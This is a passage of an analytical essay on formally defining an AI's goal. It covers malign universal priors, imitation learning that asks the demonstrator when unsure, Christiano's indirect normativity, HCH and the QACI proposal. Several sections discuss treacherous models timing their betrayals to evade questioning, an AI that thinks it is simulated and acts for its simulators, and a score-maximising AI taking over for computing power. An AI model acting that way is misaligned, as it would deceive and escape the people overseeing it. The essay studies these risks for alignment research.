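A stricter version allows only programs that consist of the supplied universe and a rule for reading it. This excludes simulators in every other universe, which no penalty on running time can guarantee. Simulators in our own universe, such as a distant civilisation or our descendants, remain because the supplied laws describe them as well. The author could exclude most of these by also supplying a rough place and date. That would leave the choice between the keyboard, the disk and the brain, and the problem of asking new questions.

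The practical obstacle is that the supplied physics has to be right. If a deterministic theory is slightly wrong, its history will probably never contain the woman, so the rule can't be applied. A theory with chance in it can give the file some small probability even if the theory isn't exact.

Supplying the laws of physics doesn't remove the need for those bits, because somebody has to discover them. A similar dispute about training AI systems appears in the discussion of *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, a post on two papers for the AAAI conference of January 2026. The first paper proves lower bounds on the difficulty of alignment that hold even in the best case. A commenter suggests that after pretraining on a large body of text, a system needs only a short pointer to the right goal. The reply is that such a pointer is a compressed index into a large set of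 hypotheses, and that building the index already requires telling the hypotheses apart. The commenter answers that some bits are much easier to get than others, as 30 trillion words or word fragments of training text hold more bits than the network can store. Both points apply here. The laws of physics are among the easier bits to get, because physicists have been collecting them for centuries anyway, whereas nobody has started on the bridge rule.

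### Kosoy's combined prior

Kosoy argued that if a simulation hypothesis compressed the laws of physics so well, people should conclude that they were almost certainly in a simulation and had bigger problems than AI. She withdrew this argument in 2021, after accepting that the simulators' advantage comes from compressing the bridge rule. In the debate under Cohen's post, she then sketched a prior that treats physics and bridge rules differently. She expects physics to be short to describe but slow to compute, and bridge rules to be quick to compute but possibly long to describe.

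The sketch draws a hypothesis at random in four steps:

1. Draw a program h from the universal prior, to play the part of physics.
2. Choose a number n, with probability proportional to n^(-1-α), where α is close to zero.
3. Build a finite automaton with n states by filling in its table of rules at random.
4. Run the output of h through the automaton.

A finite automaton is a very limited computer that reads one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of internal states. With α at 0.01, the chance that an automaton has more than 10^100 states is about one in ten, so large automata are common. Kosoy suggested that bridge rules would then have many states available even when fewer would do, so simulators would no longer gain much by making theirs short. She thought it should be possible to prove that two agents in the same universe with roughly the same information would reach similar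 conclusions as α approaches zero.

Christiano had tried something similar, but had trouble with "giant" universes that carry out every possible computation, because a bridge rule whose complexity carries no penalty can pick out any of those computations. Kosoy replied that the complexity does carry a penalty. If a program needs n particular states, the chance of finding them in a random automaton with m states is about m^-n. For 1,000 states in an automaton with a million, that chance is 10^-6000, which corresponds to about 20,000 bits. Writing the same program directly might take about 1,000 bits.

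This answers Christiano, but the same count seems to apply to the bridge rules. A ten-state rule in that automaton takes about 200 bits and a thousand-state rule about 20,000, so the shorter rule keeps its advantage. The automaton also can't count past its number of states. It would need either an astronomical number of states or a landmark to skip to one address among 10^246, so a precise address has to be part of h, where simulators can still save bits by choosing an easy one. A better version of the sketch might avoid both problems, but it isn't clear that this one achieves its purpose.

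Christiano worried more broadly that an attacker could exploit any gap between the written prior and the right one, and he listed other likely gaps, including the choice of programming language. Kosoy thought most gaps would be harmless, because a biased prior favours simulators from universes that fit the bias. Those simulators would tend to share the bias and aim at universes like their own, which would make them worse at imitating ours. Christiano preferred to match the attackers' reasoning. If simulators notice that some decisions matter more than others, the AI should notice this too and give those decisions more weight. A definition of values would then need a formal rule for importance, but importance depends on the values being defined.

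### Asking the person when the models disagree

In a 2021 paper with Neel Nanda, Cohen and Hutter leave the prior unchanged but change how the learner uses it. Their imitator asks its human demonstrator for help when unsure. It keeps a weight for each model of the demonstrator in a list, which could contain all programs that run in linear time, weighted by length. The imitator updates these weights whenever the demonstrator acts.

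Before each action, the imitator ranks the models by weight and keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. (This α is unrelated to Kosoy's.) The imitator then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. If three models give "yes" probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, the imitator says yes with probability 0.6 and no with probability 0.1, and asks 30 per cent of the time. If the kept models include an honest model and a simulators' model that reverses its answer, the lowest probability for each answer is zero, so the imitator always asks.

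The main theorems assume that the true model of the demonstrator is on the list. Call its starting weight w, and let A be the number of possible actions. Then:

- With probability at least 1 − α/w, the true model is always among those the imitator takes seriously.
- If q is the probability of asking at a given step, the expected sum of q³ over an infinite future is at most A · α^-3 · (24/w + 12).
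- As an event becomes less likely with the demonstrator in charge, the bound on its probability with the imitator in charge falls towards zero, as long as the true model stays among those the imitator takes seriously.

The third also needs the environment to treat an action the same way whoever chose it.

The paper includes a toy example in which a travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients, who leave if the recommendations don't suit them. The imitator has 531,441 models of the agent, with α set at 10^-14. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client ever left. Clients need a recommendation at about three steps in eight, so the imitator asked for help at about 4 per cent of those steps.

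The guarantees are far weaker than that performance. If the models start with equal weights, the theorem's upper bound on the sum of q³ is about 2 × 10^50, while the actual sum can't be much above 487. The bound on bad events is looser still. Over those 32,768 steps, it drops below 1 only for events that the agent herself would cause with a probability below about one in 10^(2.7 × 10^19). The authors think the bounds could be much tighter, and this example supports that. For now, the theorem is stronger evidence that the method is sound in principle than that any particular imitator is safe.

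They also admit that the true model often won't be on the list, because a computational model of a person will always differ from the person. They acknowledge that they have no general advice for estimating w, though anyone choosing α has to estimate it.

### How many questions it takes

Christiano's main objection is that the imitator may have to ask too many questions. Suppose there are N equally weighted models, one of them right, and each of the others is wrong about only one decision, a different one for each model. The imitator cannot tell which model is wrong about which decision, so it may have to ask about nearly all of those decisions. The number of questions then grows like 1/w, where w is the weight of the right model. Christiano put w for a human being at probably less than 2^(-10^14), which would make the number of questions absurdly large.

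Cohen accepted the example but disputed its relevance. He argued that if the first observation is a paragraph of text, at least half of the models with more weight than the true one will have predicted something else. As long as each observation keeps ruling out models at this rate, the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. Any models that remain at the end imitate the true model well but will depart from it later, so the important quantity is the ratio of their weight to the true model's.

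Kosoy sketched an algorithm for the case in which every model is deterministic and each answer is 0 or 1. Let ε be an upper limit on the total weight of malign models and δ a lower limit on the weight of the true one, and discard every model below δ at the start. The algorithm answers without asking only if the models are unanimous or if one side outweighs the other by more than ε, so that the malign models can't have decided the matter. Each question at least roughly halves the remaining weight until it's close to ε, and after that each question eliminates at least one model. The total is about

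log2(1/ε) + ε/δ.

With ε at 2^-20 and δ at 2^-30, this comes to 20 + 1,024 questions, which a patient person could answer. Christiano agreed that this resolves the issue for deterministic humans, and expected roughly (ε/δ)² questions for humans who behave partly at random.

The size of ε/δ is still in dispute. Christiano thought that if a model of a person takes a trillion bits, it wouldn't be surprising if the honest model took 100 bits more than a treacherous one. The ratio would then be about 2^100, and asking the questions at one per second would take 4 × 10^22 years. Cohen's best guess was that the honest model is shorter, because a treacherous model has to compute the truth and then compute whether to depart from it. Christiano's answer is his example of a short program that prints a longer one. The example shows that Cohen's reasoning isn't generally valid, but it doesn't show which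 of them is right about models of people.

They also disagreed about whether treacherous models would spread out their betrayals. One question exposes every model whose betrayal comes at that moment, so the imitator asks fewer questions if the betrayals all come at once. Cohen argued that no single model gains by timing its betrayal differently, since the benefit goes to the others. Christiano replied that a competent model avoids moments when other betrayals are likely, because the imitator will probably ask then. Christiano's argument seems better, since it doesn't require the models to cooperate.

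All of this requires a person who can answer questions. The woman could answer them while her file is still being compiled, and it would be sensible to ask her the ones on which the leading programs disagree. But nobody can ask her the definition's strangest questions, so programs that differ only on those would all remain candidates.

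## Letting the specified person decide what they value

Even if the earlier steps work and the definition picks out a program that answers questions just as the woman would, that program doesn't contain a utility function. She can say which of two cities she would rather live in, but neither she nor anyone else could rank every possible future of humanity. In Christiano's 2012 proposal, she works out what she values in an imaginary room, with an unlimited computer and as much time as she needs, and the definition adopts whatever she decides.

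He had a practical reason for leaving the question to her. He thought people facing a possible catastrophe should spend their effort on avoiding it and delegate the philosophy to someone with more time, like the woman in the definition, who has no deadline.

### The room, the computer and the answer

The construction combines two programs. H is the model of the person, which Christiano imagined as an emulation of her brain. It takes in what she perceives and returns what she does. E is the environment. Bostrom's account of the proposal in *Superintelligence* describes a virtual room with a terminal in it, connected to an idealised computer with as much memory and speed as she wants. The two programs take turns:

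(her next state, her action) = H(her state, what she perceives)

(the room's next state, what she perceives next) = E(the room's state, her action)

The definition fixes both starting states, which determine everything that happens afterwards, including the answer she eventually submits at the terminal. That answer is a mathematical fact, like the number of primes below 2^(2^100), even if nobody runs the programs.

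The computer can be enormous because nobody has to build it. She could load H onto it, set a million copies of herself to work for a thousand years each, and read their conclusions the same afternoon. She might start by designing a better way to do ethics before working on ethics itself. If she managed to compute our universe and find the Earth in it, she could also bring in simulations of other people, so that the result would no longer rest on her judgement alone.

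She can also provide many of her own safeguards. For example, she could save her state every morning so that an earlier copy can take over if a later one starts behaving oddly. But the definition has to specify some things in advance, such as how the room keeps her fed and rested, and what the answer is if she never submits one.

The definition also has to exclude the influence of the AI that will pursue the goal. That AI can't change a mathematical definition, but the woman might simulate it on her computer to see what it would do with a particular goal. Its choices would then affect what she sees, and it could behave in ways that lead her to submit a goal that is easy to satisfy. One early critic considered this a strong argument against the approach. The reply was that the room should take no input from outside, and that she shouldn't run this AI for the same reason she shouldn't run any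 other dangerous AI. She could relax the rule once she understood how to do so safely.

In Christiano's version, her answer only has to define one number, which the AI tries to make as high as possible. The simplest way to read her answer would be as a utility function, a table or program that gives every outcome a number, but the author would then have to say what counts as an outcome, in a format that can describe any possible world.

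An AI can try to raise a number that a definition has already fixed if that number depends on what the AI does. Suppose the specified person submits this: "Compute the history of the universe with these laws, find the Earth, and return a score from 0 to 1 for how well things went there." The AI is part of that history. It doesn't yet know what it will do, so it doesn't know the score, but it can consider what the score would be if its program chose one action or another. Christiano had in mind updateless decision theory, in which an agent reasons about its decision as the output of its program, wherever that program runs.

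Her answer would need a pointer to the Earth, so the problem of finding one place in a computed universe comes up again. This time, the person solving it has centuries to work on it and can look at what the pointer leads to. She also doesn't have to describe her values in full. She could instead submit a goal whose only effect is to make the AI rebuild itself into a better AI.

Christiano claimed only that the goal was precise and "not terrible", and when he announced the essay he said that people wouldn't want to run an AI with these values. He still thought the goal's precision was useful, because people could state their objections concretely and start to deal with them.

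### Acting on a goal nobody can compute

An AI running on an ordinary computer could have "maximise the number this process would produce" as its goal, and reason about the number without calculating it. An early objection was that the proposal hands the problem to nonexistent people working on nonexistent hardware, when real people might as well solve it now. That objection would be fair if somebody had to run the simulation first.

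Suppose the AI thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the woman would end up with view A of what the future should be like, and a 40 per cent chance of view B. Remaking the world to suit A is worth 1 if she would choose A and 0 if she would choose B, so its expected value is 0.6. Keeping people safe and resources intact while it finds out more might be worth 0.95 either way, in which case the AI waits. But it waits only because it expects to learn more. If it expected to be just as unsure in a million years, waiting would gain nothing, and it would remake the world for A unless some compromise scored better than 0.6.

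Finding out more can also be dangerous, because thinking takes computing power. If the number depends on thousands of years of reflection, an AI might turn everything it can reach, including people, into computers to estimate it. The best reply is that the AI shouldn't need to think for long to guess that the woman would be horrified by this. An AI that knows even roughly what she would say can rule out the worst plans, but it has to know that much before it becomes powerful enough to carry them out.

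Christiano hoped that the AI would need to understand only what a human reader of the definition understands. People can reason about what the woman would conclude, so an equally intelligent AI could too, perhaps by watching people or asking them. If the AI realises that H came from a record of a real woman, her reaction to a plan is good evidence about H's reaction. This is attractive because it would give an AI with an abstract mathematical goal a reason to ask people what they want.

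Uncertainty about what follows from definitions one already has is called logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent it, because the theory assigns probability 1 to everything that follows from what is known. An ideal reasoner who knows the definition of pi is therefore already certain of its trillionth digit. Anyone else should give each digit about a one in ten chance of being a 7 until they calculate it. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* has a section on logical uncertainty.

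The best-known theory is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016. It treats probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a mathematical statement eventually pays one dollar if the statement is true. The traders are programs that run in polynomial time, and the algorithm sets each day's prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If no trader can predict the digits of pi better than chance, the price of "this digit is a 7" must settle near ten cents, because otherwise a trader could keep profiting from the mistake indefinitely. The price of any statement with a proof approaches a dollar. If a series of provable statements follows a pattern that a fast program can recognise, the market eventually prices new statements in the series correctly well before the algorithm reaches their proofs. But the algorithm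 is far too slow to use, and there is no useful limit on how long its prices can stay wrong.

More computing power can't remove all of the uncertainty about the woman, because part of it comes from the universal prior. Gregory Chaitin proved in the 1970s that any consistent set of axioms has a limit, L, such that no proof from those axioms can show that a particular string has a description length above L. To prove that a five-million-bit program is the shortest one that fits the record, the AI would have to prove that the record's description length is five million bits. For the usual axioms of mathematics and an ordinary universal machine, L is far smaller than that. The AI can find shorter and shorter programs, but it can never be certain that it has found the person the definition refers to. (A prior that limits running time removes this obstacle, since the AI could in principle test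 every candidate.)

By late 2026 AI systems were solving open mathematical problems that human experts had long failed to solve. This makes it more plausible that an AI could reason usefully about a complicated definition. But nobody can check a guess about what one woman would decide after a thousand years the way they can check a proof in number theory. It is also hard to say what counts as a valid approximation to her answer. Two AIs with the same goal but different ways of handling logical uncertainty could do very different things with the world.

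### An AI that thinks it is simulated

The AI also needs beliefs about its surroundings, and Christiano worried about where those would come from. If it assumes its environment is a random draw from the universal prior, the malign prior argument may lead it to conclude that it is in a simulation run by someone with motives of their own.

If the AI concludes that it is in a simulation, the definition of the number stays the same, because H and E are mathematical objects that give the same answer inside a simulation as outside one. But the AI's evidence about H and E changes. It was going to learn about the woman by watching people, and it now believes that simulators chose which people it would see. It may also think that its actions mostly affect what the simulators do, and act to please them. It could then ignore the real people around it, even if its goal is perfectly specified.

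Christiano expected a properly formulated updateless decision theory to avoid the problem, and thought that if it didn't, researchers would have to solve the problem for other designs too. Someone suggested in reply that the AI should ask the hypothetical woman which prior to use. But the AI would need a prior to estimate her answer, so this could work only as a series of improvements, starting from beliefs good enough to make its estimate of her advice better than its own first assumptions. Another participant pointed out that nobody knows what the prior should be a distribution over, or whether probabilities are the right tool.

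### Whether one person is up to it

A village fool would presumably fail at the task, and one reader asked how anyone could be sure that a reasonably intelligent person would succeed. Time and computing power help only someone who can use them. The best reply is that the person only has to find someone or something slightly better at solving ethics than she is, and check the result before going further. She doesn't have to solve ethics herself. But nobody knows how much ability this takes, and a person just below the threshold may be confident of each step and still end up with nonsense.

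Isolation may also change her. Suppose that each day in the room she has a one-in-a-million chance of picking up a false belief so appealing that she never gives it up. The chance that this happens is about 31 per cent over a thousand years and about 97 per cent over ten thousand. Restarting from a saved copy works only if somebody notices the problem, and other copies of her are poor judges, since a belief that appeals to one will probably appeal to all of them. She could instead work in sessions of a single day and leave notes for a fresh copy, but her notes can pass the belief on.

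*An argument against indirect normativity* objects that distant agents could blackmail the specified person. With so much computing power, she could work out what powerful agents in other universes would do, and some of them might threaten terrible things unless she submits a goal they like. An ordinary person can't receive such a threat because she can't predict the agents in enough detail. A reply in the same discussion is that many other AI designs have this weakness. That is true but not very comforting, since here one frightened person's decisions would set the AI's goal permanently. She could refuse to investigate such agents, if she sees the danger in time.

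### Whether reflection leads to one answer

Somebody has to choose the person, the day her deliberation starts, what the room contains and how long she stays there. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that this replaces the question of what is right and wrong, which people have discussed for thousands of years, with the question of how long the simulation should run, about which nobody has any intuitions. The essay also argues that people probably wouldn't, and probably shouldn't, accept a single philosopher as sovereign, however long that philosopher has thought. It argues for Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition instead, because that proposal draws on everyone.

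These choices, such as the room and the starting day, would matter much less if reflection led almost everyone to the same values. The essay considers this possibility by picturing all utility functions as a landscape with a beacon on the highest hill, so that a traveller who stops on a lower hill will see it and move on. Christiano's approach was to let the deliberation continue until it had probably converged, which requires no theory of what people value or how their values fit together.

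But a deliberation can settle on the wrong view, or on a different view from another deliberation. The woman as she was in March and the woman as she was in April might each reach a firm conclusion after five hundred years, but not the same one. Either deliberation would look like a success on its own. Some people would also rather protect their present views than examine them, and if she enters the room in that frame of mind, she may settle on the views she already has within a week.

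A comment under *Distinctions when discussing utility functions* suggests that different ways of idealising a person might never converge. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes this further in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), arguing that if two idealised versions of a person disagree, there may be no fact about which of them has that person's true values. The person would then have to choose between them instead of discovering the answer.

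An author could run the definition from a thousand starting points and use only what the results have in common. This seems like the best available precaution. It would probably keep the broad conclusions, such as a dislike of torture, and lose the details. The author would still have to choose the starting points and decide what to do about the details, and both are choices about values.

Even if there is a right answer, she may get it slightly wrong. Suppose a million plans are equally good by her true values, and the function she submits scores each one with a small random error. The machine picks the plan with the highest score, and if the errors follow a normal distribution, that score will be about 4.9 standard deviations too high. Searching more plans makes this error larger. The error does no harm here because the plans are equally good, but real plans differ, and the most overrated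 ones may be terrible. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* concludes that it is best to avoid solutions based on mathematical optimisation altogether.

But unlike a programmer who writes a list of values, the woman can simulate what a machine would do with her function and revise it. She can also submit an instruction that doesn't call for much optimisation, such as protecting people while they decide for themselves. This seems a strong reply if she has good judgement, but it relies on her to prevent the failure the definition was supposed to prevent.

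### Judging the reasoning instead of the result

If nobody can say in advance which conclusion is right, perhaps it is easier to say which ways of reaching one are acceptable. *Legitimate Deliberation*, a post of November 2025, proposes this as an alternative to extrapolated volition, or a variation on it. It starts from a definition of endorsement. Alice endorses Bob's opinion of a claim X if

P_Alice(X, given that Bob's probability for X is p) = p.

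She expects to adopt Bob's probability when she learns it. In the 2012 proposal, the AI in effect treats the woman in the room as Bob and endorses everything she concludes about value.

Real people don't endorse even themselves so completely. The post's author wouldn't trust what he will think a year from now about what he ate yesterday, and people distrust what they think when they are drunk, exhausted or dreaming. An AI that searched for whatever people would endorse most would probably find a way to exploit their judgement. So the post distinguishes endorsement from legitimacy, the quality in good reasoning that people are trying to recognise when they endorse it. Manipulating someone into agreeing is illegitimate even if they end up sincerely convinced.

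The post lists dozens of possible marks of legitimate reasoning, such as that the argument is valid, its assumptions are few, the people affected have had a chance to object, and nobody was aiming at a particular conclusion. No short formula seems to cover them all. Solomonoff induction captures some of them but leaves the choice of universal machine open. The post therefore leaves the definition unfinished and suggests that people and AI systems should improve their understanding of legitimacy together, starting close enough to the right idea for errors to shrink over time.

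This matters for the woman in the room. When a saved copy takes over because a later one behaves oddly, it is using a rough standard of legitimacy, and whoever writes the definition could try to put a better standard into E. But the post acknowledges that leaving out one method of manipulation could be catastrophic. And an approach that needs continual correction by real people doesn't yield a fixed mathematical object.

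A commenter thinks this approach doesn't escape the problem of convergence either. He argues that people's values are underdetermined, so slightly different starting points can lead to stable conclusions that disagree. Legitimacy is itself a collection of preferences about how to reason and settle conflicts, and because people's preferences about these conflict too, they can also lead to different conclusions. He advises continuing to make choices that seem legitimate at the time, while accepting that a slightly different version of the process would have ended elsewhere. That seems right, and it means that a definition has to commit to one version.

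### Where Christiano went next

Christiano still used a person's improved judgement, but he no longer had one person think alone for centuries. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, the woman answers a question with the help of a machine that answers further questions exactly as she would. The imitated woman has such a machine too, and so on without end. If each of them thinks for an hour and asks ten questions, twelve rounds of questions involve about 1.1 trillion women. The drawback is that every problem has to break down into pieces that someone can handle in an hour.

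He called this the best precisely specified model of a human's "enlightened judgment", though also a "pretty problematic" one. Part of its appeal was that real systems could imitate it if an algorithm were trained to predict a person who can consult that same algorithm. Such a system can't be more capable than the algorithm, and it may be less capable if the person is careful, because she will refuse help that she can't check.

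*Implementing our considered judgment* also starts from a powerful prediction algorithm, and looks for a way to use it to answer any question well. A machine could then use this method to work out what it should do, and do it. Christiano would settle for a very good answer instead of the right one, since a very good machine could help to design a better one. *Indirect decision theory* applies the same approach to the theory of choice. It defines the value of a world as how good Christiano would judge it to be after idealised reflection, and defines the value of an action in the same way. An AI could then maximise the value of its actions without its designers settling which decision theory is correct. Christiano wasn't sure whether this could satisfactorily replace maximising the value of worlds.

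Christiano had changed the definition by the time the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which he founded, published its report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. The new definition starts with a real person, who delegates to a possible future person living under the AI's protection, who may delegate to another, and so on. The last person in the chain judges how well things have gone. Christiano gave two reasons for the change. An AI capable of gaining power might be unable to reason about the abstract 2012 definition, and hypothetical people very unlike real ones might reach bad conclusions. The new definition requires predictions about fairly ordinary people, which the AI should be good at making.

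A critic pointed out that the chain may lead to people in very unlikely futures, whom the AI has no practical need to predict. The people at the end of the chain may also have an interest in the outcome. Suppose they become wiser and realise that their world took a wrong turn long ago. If they say so, the AI will choose a different future, and they will never exist. Christiano said it wasn't clear how to handle this. He thought other approaches had similar problems, and that any that seemed to avoid them did so by being vague about what "values" means.

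His later research agenda doesn't depend on solving any of this first. *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* describes the agenda's aim as keeping humans in control during a competitive race to build AI, and leaves what to do with that control to politics and philosophy. A reply in *How is ARC planning to use ELK* similarly says that AI should give people the time and safety to decide for themselves how to reflect, and that every proposal its author had seen for replacing that process seemed "really bad".

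## Marking the person's situation with a unique file

In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* (2023), Tamsin Leake and Julia Persson replace Christiano's imaginary room with a short period of the woman's real life. QACI stands for "question-answer counterfactual interval", and a counterfactual is something that could have happened but didn't. The definition finds the period in a mathematically described world, changes a file on her computer, and takes the reply she would then have written.

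Leake explains the procedure in a companion dialogue. The woman's computer generates a large file of random data, say a gigabyte, and she opens it. This file is the question, but in reality it is noise, so she has nothing to answer. If it had contained a readable message, she would have spent about a week on a reply and saved that as another file. Somebody later starts an AI whose goal depends on what she would have replied to certain messages.

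The random file works as a pointer because a gigabyte of noise is very unlikely to occur anywhere else by chance. The definition can therefore refer to the woman's situation without defining a person, a computer or the Earth. A commenter on *Orthogonal's formal-goal alignment theory of change*, a post from the research group Leake co-founded, compares this with telling an AI to maximise diamonds. That would require a definition of "diamond" that still works if the AI changes its theory of physics, and the commenter considers a data file with a causal link to a human an easier target. The drawback is that this human decides what the AI does with its power. Leake got the idea of searching a whole universe for the user partly from PreDCA, Kosoy's proposal that an AI find the agent who built it.

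### Weighting the worlds

QACI considers every world that a universal quantum Turing machine can compute. Such a machine can run a quantum world without the exponential slowdown of an ordinary computer. A world-state is a full description of the machine at one step. The starting state, α, is essentially whatever is on the tape, which Leake and Persson read as a binary number N and weight in proportion to

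1 / (N + 1)².

A tape of n bits stands for a number of up to about 2^n, so its weight is roughly 2^-2n. Short starting tapes therefore get more weight than long ones, as short programs do in the universal prior, but each extra bit divides the weight by about four instead of two. At least one tape makes the machine compute our physics.

Later states of a world also get less weight, with the state after t steps weighted in proportion to 1/(t + 1)². If our world takes one step for each Planck-sized cell in its history, the present comes about 10^246 steps after the start and loses about 1,634 bits of weight. If the weight halved at every step, the loss would be about 10^246 bits, and any world old enough to contain people would have too little weight to affect the definition. Below, F(ω1, ω2) is the weight of a state ω2 as a future of ω1.

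### Finding and replacing a file

A function called Loc searches a world for a file b, using pairs of programs. The decoder, f, splits a world-state ω into the file and everything else, τ:

f(ω) = (b, τ).

The encoder, g, puts a world-state back together, so g(b′, τ) is the same world with another file, b′, in place of b. A pair counts only if the decoder can recover every file the encoder inserts:

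f(g(b′, τ)) = (b′, τ) for every b′ of the same length as b.

A decoder that contained a copy of the file would fail this test, because it would return the same file from every altered world. A decoder could still read an unrelated gigabyte and convert it into the file using a stored list of corrections. But that list would be about as long as the file, or eight billion bits, and the weighting gives a decoder that long almost no weight. This is a good reason to make the file both large and random.

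For each pair that passes, the weight is

K⁻(f, g) · δ(ω) · the average over b′ of SimilarPasts(ω, g(b′, τ)) / (steps taken by g and f).

K⁻ is a simplicity weight. A pair that an n-bit program can print gets a weight of about 2^-2n, or less if printing takes many steps. δ is the weight of the world-state within the period Loc searches. For each pair, Loc uses only the matching world-states with the highest δ, which should be the earliest ones. SimilarPasts is high when the altered world shares much of its history with the original. The division favours fast programs. The size of τ is not penalised, so the programs don't have to describe the rest of the universe.

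Loc returns a weighted set of rules, each written γ, that give the altered world for any file someone might insert. The total weight of these rules measures how easy the file is to find in that world.

### A world of five bits

Suppose a world-state has five bits. The first two give the question on the woman's screen, the third gives her answer, and the last two describe a speck of dust on her shelf. At each step she sets her answer to 1 if both question bits are 1, and to 0 otherwise. Nothing else changes. The actual state is 10010, so the question is 10, her answer is 0, and the dust bits also happen to be 10.

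The definition now asks what she would have answered if the question had been 11. Three pairs of programs find the file 10 in this world:

| What the pair reads and writes | Altered state | Next state | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screen | 11010 | 11110 | 1 |
| The dust | 10011 | 10011 | 0 |
| The screen, with 11 and 00 swapped | 00010 | 00010 | 0 |

All three pairs pass the test because each can read back whatever it wrote, but only the plain screen pair shows her the intended question. Suppose the plain screen and dust pairs each take 10 bits, the swapping pair takes 13, and the other factors are equal. Since each bit counts twice, the weights are in the ratio 64:64:1, and the right answer gets 64/129, or just under half. A longer random file would almost certainly not match the dust, which would leave only the two screen pairs. The right answer would then get 64/65, or about 98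 per cent.

### Getting a reply

Two more large files tie the question to the right world and time. People make one of them, μ1, before the question, and the other, μ2, after the question but before they start the AI. Leake and Persson would probably fill them with things like an explanation of QACI, the AI's code, a copy of Wikipedia and a language model. The definition locates μ1, then searches the futures of that world-state for both the question q and μ2. It keeps the locations only if

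F(state with q, state with μ2) > F(state with μ2, state with q),

so that μ2 is more in the question's future than the question is in the future of μ2. A character in Leake's dialogue calls this "a bit hacky". It is there to put the question before the AI's launch, when the AI can't yet have influenced the woman.

The definition gets the reply separately from this comparison, by replacing q with a message q′ and running Loc again on the futures of the altered world. The message is supposed to influence the reply because the search starts from a world in which she received it. No formula requires the reply to come before the AI's launch, although Loc's bias toward early states makes that more likely.

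A search for any reply at all would return whatever strings are easiest to find, such as a row of zeros. So a reply counts only if it carries a signature:

signed reply = H(reply, q′) followed by the reply.

H is a hash function, which turns any data into a string of fixed length that looks random and changes completely if the data change. The signature is 2^31 bits long, or about 268 megabytes. Leake and Persson require H to take longer to compute than f and g are allowed to run, since otherwise a short decoder could compute signatures itself and extract signed replies from noise. H must also require too much computation for the AI, whatever trick it uses, but little enough for people to manage. They suggest a quantum computation, with the AI confined to classical computers, but don't name a function that meets all these conditions.

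### Scoring the actions

The woman's reply has to be an expression in a formal mathematical language that defines a scoring function u. This gives each action the AI could take a number from 0 to 1. The opening message might be "return a good scoring of actions", with zeros filling the rest of the gigabyte. With simple averaging, the final score of an action a is

Score(a) = the sum of W · (the average of u(a) over her possible replies).

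The sum covers all starting states and all locations that satisfy the order comparison. W is the product of the weights of the starting state and of the locations of μ1, μ2 and q. It also includes a simplicity weight for information that the searches share, such as how to read a laptop's memory in terms of physics. Each search then has to specify little more than a date and a range of memory.

The AI outputs one action it expects to score well, and stops. Leake suggests the action could be a Linux command, and expects it to build and launch a better AI. Until then people have to contain the AI very strictly, because it cares only about its score and would take over the world for more computing power if it could. A commenter on the dialogue thinks these constraints mean the AI would probably have to be strongly superintelligent before the plan works, so people couldn't start with a weak version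 and gradually increase its abilities.

### The future of the altered world

In the five-bit world, running the rules forward from the altered state gave her answer. Leake and Persson's sketch of F instead multiplies the chance that the machine, starting from α, is in state ω1 after some number of steps by the chance that it is in ω2 after at least as many steps.

In a deterministic world the altered state never occurs, so it has zero weight and F gives it no futures. In a quantum world it can occur in another branch, where the noise came out as q′. But F then counts later states in every branch, including those where the woman received a different file, because the formula doesn't require ω2 to descend from ω1. The signature partly fixes this, since normally only someone who received q′ would sign a reply to it. Starting the machine from the altered state would fix it more directly.

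Leake isn't strongly confident in this part of the mathematics and asks readers to find errors in it. Another critic asked more broadly whether people would endorse this way of defining counterfactuals, and suggested keeping several definitions. The reply was that the formulas might define the wrong counterfactual but wouldn't leave it undefined. That is true, but an exact formula for the wrong counterfactual still gives the wrong person's answer.

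### Many weeks in place of one long stay

A week is too short to work out what the future should be like. But because the woman's reply is a mathematical expression, it can include a further question, such as

QACI("Here are my notes so far: …").

The value of this expression is whatever she would reply to that message. The next version of her begins the same week with the notes in her file, and can pass on her own notes the same way. In a gigabyte file, the signature leaves about 730 megabytes free. Around 52,000 of these weeks add up to a thousand years, although each version must spend part of her week reading. No version spends more than a week on the task, which should avoid some of the effects of long isolation.

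The definition passes the world and question location it has already found to her expression, and later questions reuse them. Leake does this because errors would otherwise accumulate. If every question needed a new search with a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, a chain of a hundred questions would have only a 37 per cent chance of getting every location right.

Ordinary accidents accumulate too. If she has a one-in-10,000 chance each week of failing to reply, perhaps because a truck hits her, a chain of 52,000 weeks fails more than 99 per cent of the time. Leake suggests giving the same problem to many versions of her, so that later ones can ignore missing or incoherent replies. With three versions at each step and independent accidents, the chance that all three fail at the same step anywhere in the chain is about one in 19 million. Adding versions doesn't help if a mistaken idea appeals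 to all of them.

Her reply can include the solution to a problem that no computer can solve, such as whether a given program ever stops, and the next version of her would find the correct answer in her file. This could be extremely useful, but an expression that runs enormous programs might also run one containing a dangerous agent. Leake suggests either never using computations that large, or waiting until the hypothetical researchers have proved them safe or have slowly built a trustworthy AI to help.

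One critic called QACI a minor variation on Christiano's proposal involving a woman who can consult copies of herself. The structure is similar, but Christiano wanted to train an algorithm to imitate the woman, which takes many examples of her answers. QACI needs only one file because it uses the file to locate the person, not to teach the AI what that person is like.

### Misplaced files

Leake distinguishes naive mislocation, in which the search finds the wrong thing by accident, from adversarial mislocation, in which somebody arranges for it to. The dust in the five-bit world is a naive case. A more realistic one is a backup of the question file on another disk. A pair of programs that reads the backup passes every test, but replacing the backup doesn't change what the woman sees, so she looks at the original noise and writes nothing.

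This location can keep its weight even though it leads to a signed reply only by chance. The definition rescales the replies for each question location so that their weights add up to 1. Leake and Persson do this so that a good question location doesn't lose weight just because its reply is hard to find. A location with no replies stays at zero, but in a quantum world almost any string turns up in some branch by chance. If a location has only these accidental replies, rescaling still raises their total weight to 1, however small it was. The signature therefore does much less to remove bad question locations than it first seems. A minimum weight for replies might fix this, but somebody would have to choose yet another number.

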